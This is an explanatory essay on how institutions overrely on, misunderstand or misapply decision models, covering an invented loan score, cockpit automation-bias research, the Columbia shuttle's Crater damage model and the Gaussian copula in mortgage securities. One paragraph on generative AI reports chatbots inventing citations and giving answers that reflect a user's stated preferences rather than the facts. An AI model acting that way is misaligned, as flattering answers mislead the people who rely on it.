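# Overreliance, shallow understanding and ignored limits in automated decision tools, from bank risk models to generative AI

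## Three ways of misusing a decision tool

A decision tool is a model or program that acts by itself or whose output people act on. Banks use decision tools to limit lending and trading losses, hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse, welfare agencies use them to calculate debts, and lawyers and consultants now draft documents with chatbots. Most of these tools contain a model, a simplified calculation that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, a score or a text. Institutions that use models to make decisions have failed publicly many times, from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 to recent court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Three failures recur: people rely on an output more than its accuracy justifies, do not understand how the tool produced it, or act on it outside limits that a colleague had already written down.

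### A loan score and the wrong borrowers

An invented lender illustrates the differences. Its analysts build a score from the repayment records of 50,000 salaried borrowers. Applicants get points for monthly income, years with the same employer and a clean payment history, and anyone above a cut-off gets a loan. The score works well, and only 3 of every 100 salaried applicants above the cut-off default. The lender earns £5 on each £100 loan that a borrower repays and loses £50 on each default, so 100 loans make a profit of 97 × 5 − 3 × 50 = £335.

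Then the sales department starts using the same score for self-employed applicants, although an analyst had written months earlier, on page 14 of the score's documentation, that it had been tested on salaried applicants only. A plumber's last three months of income are a much poorer guide to her next three than a clerk's are. "Years with the same employer" has no clear meaning for her, so staff type in the age of her business, and the tool still produces a score. But 12 in 100 of the self-employed applicants above the cut-off default, so the lender loses £160 on every 100 loans to them (88 × 5 − 12 × 50 = −160). It would break even at about 9 defaults in 100.

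*Overreliance* is accepting an output more readily than its accuracy in that kind of case justifies. A loan officer who approves everyone above the cut-off without further checks is behaving sensibly when his applicants are clerks, since extra checks might cost more than they save. He overrelies when he treats the plumber the same way, because the score is less accurate in the plumber's case.

*Shallow understanding* is being able to use a tool without being able to explain how it reaches its output or when it fails. The officer knows which boxes to fill in but doesn't know that the formula depends on steady income.

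An *ignored limit* is a restriction on a tool's valid use that someone in the institution knew about but that did not govern the decision. In this case, the restriction is the one stated on page 14.

These three misuses often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The analyst who wrote page 14 understands the score, so if she approves its extension because the sales director wants more loans, she ignores a limit she fully understands. An officer who has never opened the documentation, but whose branch is next to a hospital and sees only salaried nurses, doesn't understand the score but happens to use it within its limits. Another officer might run the plumber through the score in breach of page 14, then ask for two years of accounts and decide on those. He has ignored the limit but hardly relied on the score. If nobody had ever noticed that the records covered only salaried people,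 the lender would have overrelied on the score with no known limit to ignore. These distinctions matter because training would help the officer who does not understand the formula but not the analyst, who needs somebody able to overrule the sales director.

In the clerks' case, the score itself was not wrong. *Model risk* is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, and the US Federal Reserve gave those as its two main sources in a 2011 letter to banks. A wrong model contains an error, such as an analyst's mistake in adding up the points, and it harms even users who follow every instruction. When a sound model is wrongly used, someone could check every line of the lender's formula and find no error, because the problem is using that formula for that applicant. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the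 earlier guidance in April 2026, US bank supervisors likewise accept that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The boundary depends on what the lender said the score was for. If the lender had commissioned a score for all applicants, the same formula would count as a wrong model. This is one reason to write down a tool's purpose before anyone uses it, and it shapes two standard safeguards. *Validation* is testing, before and during use, whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose, so checking soundness alone is not enough. *Effective challenge* is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. The analyst of page 14 had the expertise but may not have had the standing.

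The lender may not notice this for a long time. If one loan in ten goes to a self-employed borrower, the average profit on 100 loans falls from £335 to about £286, and a manager who watches only the total sees a slightly weaker year.

### What researchers learned from cockpits

Most of the terms for these failures come from aviation, where computers took over flying tasks early and researchers studied the effects on crews. More than a decade of this research had shown that automation could affect pilots in subtle and unexpected ways, according to a report from the US National Academies. The report lists similar effects in medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping.

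In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three problems with how people use automation. *Misuse* is overreliance by operators, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside it. In the invented lender, abuse might consist of cutting the time for each application to four minutes once the score arrives. The officer would be left with only the tasks the software doesn't do, and no time to disagree with it.

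*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much and too little reliance. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See say misuse occurs when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so rely on automation inappropriately. That description fits the loan officer but not the analyst or the sales director, who know about page 14 and go ahead anyway, so ignored limits need their own category.

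*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output and discount contrary information. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots flying simulated scenarios with computerised instruments, attributes it to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes two kinds of mistake that result. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the officer approves the plumber although the bank statements on his desk show her takings falling. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. If the lender's software checks payslips for forgery and misses a forged one, an officer who would once have checked it himself may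 not look at it.

Knowing more about a tool does not reliably protect people from this sort of lapse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency (slack monitoring of automation when other tasks compete for attention) appears in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. The problem persists with newer technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted work, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

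Disuse, by contrast, usually stems in large part from false alarms. Suppose the lender adds a fraud alert, and 20 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent. The alert catches 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,980 honest applications. The officers therefore receive 499 false alerts along with the 18 real ones, so only about one alert in 29 is correct. After some weeks of opening files and mostly finding nothing, they dismiss the alerts without checking them, including the real ones.

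Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers trading false alarms against missed cases without considering how rare the condition is. A stricter setting might catch only 14 of the frauds and flag 1 honest application in 200. With about 50 false alerts, more than one alert in five would be genuine. The stricter setting detects fewer frauds, but it may stop more of them if officers read its alerts and ignore those from the looser setting.

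Any cure for overreliance therefore cannot simply make people suspicious. Misuse and disuse can even share a cause. The book chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) explains that both can occur when operators don't realize they can choose between using the machine and doing the job by hand, or when they misjudge how useful each option would be.

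Lee and See want trust to match a tool's capability, which they call good *calibration*. They also want *resolution*, meaning that trust should rise and fall as capability does. An officer whose trust in the score matches its average accuracy across all applicants would look well calibrated in a survey. But if he trusts it equally for the clerk and the plumber, he misjudges how far to trust it for each of them. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. The two can differ under a heavy workload, as when an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock goes along with a score he does not much believe in.

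### Welcome numbers and well-dressed ones

People often accept one output more easily than another because it looks better, which can mean that it is favourable or that it is polished. A *favourable output* suits the user's interests or wishes, such as a lower risk figure for a trader or an approval for a loan officer on commission. A *polished output* has a precision, fluency or format that suggests quality, whether or not it is correct. "Probability of default: 2.37%" is more polished than "probably fine", but there may be no basis for the decimals.

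Users have little reason to question outputs that benefit them, so mistakes in those outputs go uncorrected. Suppose a lender's scoring tool produces 50 mistaken approvals and 50 mistaken refusals in a year. Loan officers on commission recheck the refusals, since each one costs them money, and correctly approve 40 of the 50 good applicants. They have no reason to recheck approvals, so the lender is left with 50 mistaken approvals and 10 mistaken refusals, even though every correction was honest and right.

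A polished presentation can sway even a reader who has nothing to gain, so its influence needs another explanation. Readers who cannot check the substance probably judge it by the presentation, which is usually reasonable. Someone who reports a figure to two decimal places has generally measured something, and someone who writes a clear, well-organised page has generally thought about the subject. Lee and See list how a system displays information among the influences on trust, and they cite research in which wording alone changed the appeal of software. "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones.

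An experiment could in principle separate the effect of a favourable result from the effect of polished presentation. Reversing the result while keeping the layout would show how much acceptance depends on favourability, and removing the decimals and formatting while keeping the result would show how much depends on polish. The remedies also differ. Plainer reports will not help much when the number is welcome, because people would accept it even in a rough note. The lender instead needs a checker whose pay does not depend on the answer. Polish can still mislead an independent checker, and going back to the underlying data or the original source helps with that.

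*Generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, makes polish a less reliable sign of accuracy. A *fabricated citation* is a reference, quotation or event that such a system has invented and that someone presents as real. A case name with a volume and page number used to be decent evidence that the writer had looked the case up, because inventing one took effort and risked disgrace. A chatbot produces real and invented citations with equal ease. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI systems also often give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts. A false answer can therefore be both well written and what the reader wanted to hear, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two persuaded them.

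### Judging from failures

Five questions help identify which failure occurred in a real case. Who relied on the output? What did they understand about how the tool produced it? Had anyone recorded the limit, and if so, where? Whose interests did the output serve? Who bore the loss?

At the lender, the officers and the sales director relied on the score, but only the analyst understood it. The score's limit was stated on page 14 of a document that the officers had no reason to open. The approvals suited everyone on commission, while the losses fell on the shareholders and on a plumber with a debt she could not repay. The last two questions belong together because people who will bear the loss from an error have a reason to check an answer they like, and the staff on commission did not bear these losses.

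Much of the evidence about real cases comes from official inquiries and court judgments, which have the serious weakness that they begin with a failure. Suppose 200 lenders use a score beyond the group they tested it on, and 4 of them lose enough money to bring on a public inquiry. Each inquiry finds that the lender ignored a limit of the score. Someone who reads all 4 reports may conclude that ignoring limits leads to disaster, although in this example disaster followed only 2 times in 100. To learn whether ignoring limits raised the danger, the reader would also need to know how many lenders kept to their limits and how many of those failed anyway, and no inquiry sets out to count them.

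Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether someone was reckless. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one memo that proved right. The managers may have had a hundred memos, most of them warning of things that never happened, and the right one may not have stood out at the time. So a recorded limit is weak evidence of recklessness by itself. It is stronger evidence when the records show that the person who made the decision had read the warning or had asked for it to be removed.

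Inquiries also cannot show how often reliance goes well. That requires a comparison with people who work without the tool. In one of Skitka's laboratory tasks, students with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without the aid did, but they still scored better overall.

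## The space shuttle Columbia and a damage model used outside its tests, 2003

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, and all seven astronauts aboard died. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in its leading edge. On re-entry, superheated air flowed through the hole and melted the aluminium structure behind it. NASA had known about the strike since the second day of the flight. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at its contractor Boeing estimated the damage with a model called Crater, and managers concluded that the crew could land safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the result of a seven-month independent investigation, gives the fullest account of how they reached that conclusion.

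### An equation fitted to small pieces

Light, brittle tiles covered the shuttle's underside and kept the heat of re-entry away from its aluminium skin. Crater estimated how deep a piece of debris would penetrate a tile. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to judge whether ice falling off the tank could do harm. The equation was:

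p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × F^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, d and L are the diameter and length of the debris, and F is its density. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, and V₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's hard coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from test results, not from physical theory.

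*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), Boeing's briefing slides on the strike, works through a case in which foam 20 inches long and 6 inches across hits the wing at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees. At that angle, only about 125 feet per second of the speed is directed into the tile. With V₀ set at 33 feet per second, the equation gives a depth of 3.37 inches.

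Engineers had checked Crater only against debris of at most 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. They tested nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. Crater was conservative in these tests, predicting more damage than occurred, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said its precision was unknown outside those limits.

During the flight, *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface* (Ortiz, Green and colleagues, 2003) gave two possible sizes for the foam, 20 × 16 × 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches) and 20 × 10 × 6 inches (1,200 cubic inches). Boeing's slides used the larger size, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece (3 cubic inches). The board thought the smaller size was closer to the truth, which made its best estimate 400 times. At the density Boeing assumed, the test piece weighed about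 2 grams, and the foam weighed about 1.2 kilograms at the larger size or 760 grams at the smaller.

The size of this jump was easy to miss because volume is not one of Crater's inputs. The foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within the validated ranges. Of the figures describing the debris, only the diameter was outside its range, at 6 inches against a maximum of 2.

### The weekend analysis

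A Boeing engineer in Houston ran Crater over the weekend of 18 and 19 January. He was formally trained and certified, but he had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Until then, more experienced engineers at Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen every Crater analysis, but he did not consult them. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston that month. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would raise the risk to missions until the end of 2003.

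Parker and colleagues listed nine combinations of location and tile type, and in six of them the predicted damage was deeper than the thickest tile at that location. In the worst case, the foam was predicted to go 4.7 inches into a tile no more than 2.8 inches thick. Taken literally, these results meant exposed aluminium and a possible burn-through on re-entry.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, discounted this for two reasons. Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests with small pieces, and it did not account for the denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The team judged that the foam would stop at that layer. The board found that the team had assumed this "without theoretical or experimental validation".

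Boeing's thermal analysts then used that judgement to calculate how hot the wing would get with part of the dense layer still in place, and found no burn-through in the cases they had finished. A manager who heard that "thermal analysis" showed no burn-through might have taken it for independent confirmation, but the result depended on the assumption that the foam had not gone all the way through.

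The wing's leading edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite about 0.23 inches thick, rather than tiles. The team used a similar equation for these panels, which engineers had validated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice to help designers choose a panel thickness. The equation gave a penetration depth of 0.23 inches for a strike at 15 degrees and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees, so anything steeper than 15 degrees would go through. On one possible debris path, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees.

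The team set this result aside too, because foam is softer and less dense than ice. Foam could be expected to do less damage than a piece of ice the same size, but the ice cylinder weighed about 34 grams, and even the smaller estimate of the foam was about 22 times as heavy. Boeing's slides recorded that there was no data from foam tests on this material. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the reasoning, but nobody ran another analysis of the leading edge.

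Investigators ran the missing test after the accident. On 7 July 2003 they fired a 1,200-cubic-inch piece of foam weighing 1.67 pounds at a leading-edge panel. The foam punched a hole about 16 inches square, the aviation journalist Warwick reported, and the damage surprised the people running the test.

### How the caveat disappeared

At seven in the morning on 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside the range of its test data.

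That second warning came at the end of the slide about the test data, which was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The slide's last two lines described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, but not the ratio between them.

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, analysed this slide, and the board printed his criticism. He counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" occur five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a largely irrelevant test to damage that would kill everyone aboard. The engineers wrote "cubic inches" in three different ways. Tufte also thought the title was misleading, because "conservatism" described the model and not the likely state of the wing. He suggested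 replacing it with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models." The board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake, and it criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers.

An hour later McCormack summarised the work for the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The engineers' briefing had taken 40 minutes. His summary took about three and included none of their charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, the place it hit and the angle, but he did not mention that the tool was being used outside its tested range. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean replacing tiles after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes left out the debris strike.

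The slide's layout probably did not decide the matter, though Tufte's criticism explains how someone could read the slide and miss the point. The engineers at the first briefing had given the warning aloud, and nobody showed the slide at the second meeting. Programme managers had also made up their minds much earlier. On 17 January, before the analysis had begun, they were already telling colleagues that the strike posed no safety problem. The slide was clumsy, but its headline was welcome, and that seems to have mattered more.

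### Doubt in one direction

The team used the same small tests both to reject the depth that Crater predicted and to support its belief that Crater errs on the safe side. But if tests on 3 cubic inches of foam are a poor guide to how deep the damage from 1,920 cubic inches would be, they are also a poor guide to whether Crater's prediction is too high or too low. The team required support from outside the tested range for the alarming number but not for the reassuring conclusion. The same pattern recurred in 2012, when JPMorgan staff dismissed a high risk figure from their own model.

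The engineers wanted photographs of the wing, which the military could have taken from the ground or from space. The board counted three separate requests from engineers and managers. Ham ended the effort on 22 January, about 90 minutes after the military had begun to prepare. Managers told the team that they would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need. To show such a need, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures. The board called this a reversal of the usual rule, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe.

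Favourable results also reached more people than unfavourable ones. An engineer at NASA's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case heat had reached the wheel well. He sent his favourable results to a wide group that included the Debris Assessment Team, but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few selected engineers.

In fairness, Crater had reported damage in some tests where the tile showed none, and the tile did have a dense layer that the model left out. An engineer who took every Crater result at face value would have raised many false alarms, which are a common cause of disuse.

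Boeing's own figures weaken the reply. Much of Crater's overprediction concerned the tile's coating, which small pieces of foam often failed to break. According to Parker and colleagues, a 3-cubic-inch piece had to travel at about 208 feet per second to break the coating, so it would not have done so at the 125 feet per second in their example. For the large piece, they put the threshold at only 33 feet per second. The coating would therefore have given much less protection against the foam that hit *Columbia* than against the small pieces in the tests. The slides also warned that foam could do significant damage once it got through the coating.

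The engineers had one earlier strike of roughly the right scale for comparison. In 1992, on mission STS-50, *Columbia* lost a similar piece of foam and returned with a gouge half an inch deep. Crater predicted 0.53 inches for that strike, so it barely overpredicted the damage. This is weak evidence, because the engineers had to estimate the conditions, and an angle just two degrees steeper would have raised the prediction to 1.60 inches. They also labelled the 33-feet-per-second threshold a flight value rather than a test value, so they may have chosen it to fit STS-50, in which case the agreement would partly reflect that choice. But even with the threshold doubled, Crater predicted a depth of 2.49 inches for the new strike, more than the thickness of some of the tiles.

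Soon after the accident, the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* that Boeing had judged Crater conservative from "a very small number of samples". Her objection seems right. The tests gave the team good reason to doubt the figure of 4.7 inches, but very little reason to believe that the tile had held. Nobody knew whether it had, which was a strong argument for taking the pictures. It is still unknown whether Crater was right about the tiles, since the fatal damage was to the leading edge.

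The board found that NASA's tools for evaluating debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate before, during and after launch, according to findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now. More capable structural simulations existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this work because of the time needed to check them against real impacts. The board also found that an inexperienced analyst had used Crater well outside its test data, that the team's conclusions about the leading edge rested mainly on judgement, and that nobody had fully presented the assumptions to the managers. It wanted managers to demand a range of uncertainty with each answer, and engineers to provide it.

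### Six safe landings

Managers also trusted the shuttle's record. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle, but foam came off on most flights. The board found that with each safe landing, NASA's staff saw the foam less as a danger and more as something that required repairs between flights.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an anomaly, which would have required managers to resolve it before the next launch. The managers declined, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return. One argument for continuing to fly was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. Ham reread that argument while *Columbia* was in orbit and wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and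 still is". Three days later, at the meeting on 24 January, she asked whether they had not seen pieces of this size before.

The figure of 112 flights made the record look stronger than it was, because most of those flights had not lost a large piece from that part of the tank. The board could identify only six earlier flights that had, and two of those were discovered after the accident. If each such loss had carried a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still have landed safely about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Six safe landings therefore could not rule out a risk that no manager would knowingly have accepted.

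Ham had another reason not to press for more information. On 21 January she told colleagues that there was "not much we can do about it" during the flight. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether a second shuttle, *Atlantis*, could have rescued the crew. A rescue would have needed faultless preparation and a launch between 10 and 15 February, before *Columbia*'s crew ran out of the canisters that cleaned their air. The board judged a rescue conceivable if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight, the day Ham stopped the request for pictures.

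## The Gaussian copula and mortgage securities, 2004 to 2008

The Gaussian copula is a formula for estimating how many loans in a pool will default together. Banks and credit rating agencies used it routinely for years, whereas the engineer who ran Crater during *Columbia*'s last flight had used that tool only twice before. Banks and agencies applied the formula to securities built from company debt and, with worse results, from American home loans. Losses on the home-loan securities helped bring the global banking system close to collapse in autumn 2008. Salmon (2009), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, a Wired cover story, blamed people who had trusted the formula without understanding it. Interviews with the people who built and used it suggest he was right about some users and wrong about others.

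### Slicing a pool of loans

A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) turns one pool of loans or bonds into several investments with different risks. A bank sets up a separate legal entity, which buys the pool and pays for it by selling claims on the borrowers' repayments, divided into slices called *tranches*. If the pool holds $100 million of loans, the lowest tranche might absorb the first $5 million of losses, the middle or *mezzanine* tranche the next $15 million, and the senior tranche anything beyond that. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest because they lose money first. Mortgage-backed securities have much the same structure, with home loans in the pool.

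The senior tranche is safe unless many loans default at once. If each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting and the defaults are unrelated, a pool of several thousand loans will lose close to 5% and practically never 20%. If a recession can cause many of the borrowers to default at the same time, a 20% loss becomes possible. Anyone valuing the tranches therefore needs an estimate of correlation, the tendency of the loans to default together.

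*'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014), traces the formula to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked it out between 1987 and 1991 for pools of bank loans. J.P. Morgan built a similar model into its credit risk software in 1997. David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, then adapted a method actuaries used to price joint annuities, which keep paying after one spouse dies. Because a death raises the surviving spouse's own risk of dying, actuaries used a *copula*, a function that combines the separate probabilities of two events into a probability that both happen. Li replaced deaths with company defaults, which let modellers estimate when companies would default as well as whether they would. A copula is *Gaussian* when it combines the probabilities using the bell-shaped normal distribution.

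### The formula and a bad year

The simplest version gives each borrower a score:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is a factor that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the shared factor matters. A borrower defaults when X falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the overall chance of default is p. The threshold is N⁻¹(p), where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. For a 5% default probability, the threshold is −1.645.

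For any given M, only luck separates one borrower from another. In a large pool, the share that defaults is then simply the probability that Z is low enough to push X under the threshold:

default rate given M = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

When the economy is so bad that only 1 in 100 possible states is as bad or worse, M = −2.326. With a correlation of 0.05, the expression in square brackets is (−1.645 + 0.224 × 2.326) ÷ 0.975, or about −1.15, and 12% of the pool defaults. With a correlation of 0.30, it is (−1.645 + 0.548 × 2.326) ÷ 0.837, or about −0.44, and 33% defaults.

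If lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan, the bad state costs the $100 million pool about $12 million at the lower correlation, and the tranche that absorbs losses only above 20% loses nothing. At the higher correlation, the pool loses about $33 million, so the tranche loses $13 million of its $80 million. A narrower tranche covering only losses between 20% and 30% would be worthless. The chance that losses pass 20% rises from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 23, although each loan is as risky as before and the pool's average loss is still 5%.

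Losses in ordinary times are a poor guide to which of the two pools an investor holds. When the economy is average (M = 0), the pool with a correlation of 0.05 loses 4.6%, while the pool with a correlation of 0.30 loses only 2.5%. An investor who watched both through several quiet years could easily conclude that the 0.30 pool was safer, although it is the more dangerous of the two.

### Faults that users already knew

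Modellers had several complaints about the formula before the crisis. The normal distribution has thin tails, meaning extreme draws are very rare, so the Gaussian copula tends to underestimate how often disasters occur. The formula is also static. Its shared factor takes one value for the whole period, and it does not describe how a crisis begins, spreads or changes the correlation.

Market prices revealed another fault in the formula. In 2003 and 2004 the main banks set up trading in standard tranches based on fixed lists of companies, and modellers could run the formula backwards to find which correlation matched each tranche's price. The model treats correlation as a property of the pool, so all the tranches of one pool should have yielded the same figure, but they never did. The safest tranche always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones. One market participant attributed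 this to buyers' habits, saying that the formula might justify extra interest of 0.03 percentage points on the safest tranche, but nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10. Modellers could make the formula fit every price by using a different correlation for each tranche, but this contradicted the formula's assumption.

Some of the warnings came from outside the banks. Salmon reports that in 1998 Paul Wilmott, a consultant and lecturer in quantitative finance, called correlations between financial quantities "notoriously unstable". Banks regularly asked the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie to explain Li's copula, and each time he told them it was not suitable for risk management or valuation.

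In May 2005 the unstable correlations cost traders a lot of money. Hedge funds had been selling *protection*, a kind of insurance against default, on the lowest tranches of the standard lists and buying it on the mezzanine tranches. They earned more from the protection they sold than they paid for what they bought, and they chose the amounts so that a general rise or fall in companies' creditworthiness would leave them roughly even. The trade depended on correlation not falling, because high correlation makes very small losses more likely, as in the average year above, and that benefits anyone who insures the lowest tranche.

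On 5 May the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk status in an otherwise healthy economy. Trouble confined to two companies threatens the lowest tranche but hardly affects the others. According to *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), one large hedge fund then seems to have closed its position by buying back protection on the lowest tranches. The price of that protection rose, and other funds with the same trade rushed to close their positions. The price of mezzanine protection fell, so the funds lost on both sides of the trade. On some days no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices.

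A banker told the Financial Times that month that people had thought the models "almost infallible". A market participant interviewed by MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 rejected that explanation, saying that nobody was stupid enough to think such a trade safe if anything else changed. He was speaking after the event, but they find his account plausible because correlation traders made their living from changes in correlation. The formula also did not account for how many other funds held the same position. The losses were large for some funds but did not bankrupt any well-known firm, and banks kept using the model.

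### Modellers who disliked their own model

Salmon mainly accused managers of ignorance. He wrote that the modellers should have been more aware of the formula's weaknesses but did not make the big investment decisions. In his account, the managers who did lacked the mathematics to follow the model, though they could understand a single correlation number, and they were earning too much to stop. Li himself had told the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model.

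MacKenzie and Spears use the phrase "model dopes" for people who accept a model's output without thinking, and they found none among the modellers. They drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with modellers. Since anyone interviewed after the crash had reason to claim earlier doubts, they give most weight to the eight modellers they interviewed before the summer of 2007. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of the five were critical. Two of the critics had made important technical contributions to it. One modeller called it an elaborate way of filling in prices between known ones, rather than a model. The mildest of the five, a junior modeller at a hedge fund, praised its speed and flexibility but conceded that its tails were too thin.

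Five opinions are a small sample, and the losses of 2005 may have made some of them more negative, as MacKenzie and Spears acknowledge. Still, it is hard to call these modellers naive about a formula they had helped to develop, when they were listing its defects in recorded interviews a year before the crash. The interviews provide much less evidence about the managers above them, so Salmon's account of the managers could be correct even if every modeller was sceptical.

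### Profit on the first day

Specialists who disliked the formula had no good alternative for CDOs until about 2005. Better candidates appeared over the next few years, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that had switched to one of them.

Pay was a large part of the reason. Most of these deals ran for five to ten years, and traders wanted the bank to record the whole expected profit on the day they signed. Suppose a trader sold a ten-year deal for 100 when it was worth 95. The whole profit of 5 counted towards that year's bonus if the bank booked it immediately. Spread over the life of the deal, the profit came to 0.5 a year, and almost every trader would have left before the deal ended.

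Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had booked future profits in this way without restraint. Auditors then became stricter and wanted the inputs to a valuation to be observable and the profit to be reasonably certain. But they accepted a correlation as observed if a bank had derived it from market prices with the Gaussian copula, partly because that was the standard model. The bank's risk controllers, who judged whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal, nearly always used the same model, so a trader who offset the risks more accurately with a better model might still have looked reckless to them.

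Traders at different firms also negotiated in terms of the correlation that the formula implied, which worked only if both sides used it. Every month, a service called Totem asked banks to price a set of hypothetical CDOs and sent each bank the others' anonymous answers, so that its accountants could see how far its traders' prices were from the average. A J.P. Morgan team had devised the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for internal valuations only a year later, because by then everyone else had.

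One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that if he invented a much better formula, other banks would go on setting prices with the old one. Trades that were correct by his formula would then lose money, perhaps for years, and he would be gone by the time events proved him right. In January 2007 an interviewee said that a model in an investment bank was mainly "a device for being able to book P&L", or profit and loss.

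These modellers relied heavily on the formula even though they trusted it very little. More training would have changed nothing, because they already knew what a course could have taught them. Auditors and controllers checked valuations, but much of that work was comparing a bank's valuations with its competitors', a check that every bank would pass if all were wrong in the same direction. Salmon said in a Marketplace radio interview, *Did math formula cause financial crisis* (2009), that a few users would have lost only their own money, and that the trouble came when the whole system adopted the formula.

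This does more to explain why the formula survived than why banks nearly failed. The derivatives desks that MacKenzie and Spears studied had scattered losses of around a billion dollars each in the crisis. A global bank would have to lose roughly $20 billion to $50 billion to be destroyed, and losses on that scale came from a different kind of CDO.

### Ratings built on ratings

These other CDOs held tranches of mortgage-backed securities instead of company debt. The International Monetary Fund estimated losses of $290 billion on CDOs of mortgage-backed and similar securities, the largest single category of losses in the crisis (MacKenzie, 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*). Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on such CDOs, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

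Most buyers depended on the rating agencies, which grade debt from AAA (safest) downwards. One group of analysts at each agency rated the mortgage-backed securities, and a separate group then rated these CDOs by feeding those ratings into software based on the Gaussian copula. Standard & Poor's program, released in November 2001, used a correlation of 0.3 between two securities of the same type. Moody's later used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that Standard & Poor's had too little data for a reliable estimate, so it reused the number it already applied to companies in the same industry. Standard & Poor's had chosen that number partly because it reproduced the ratings from an older method.

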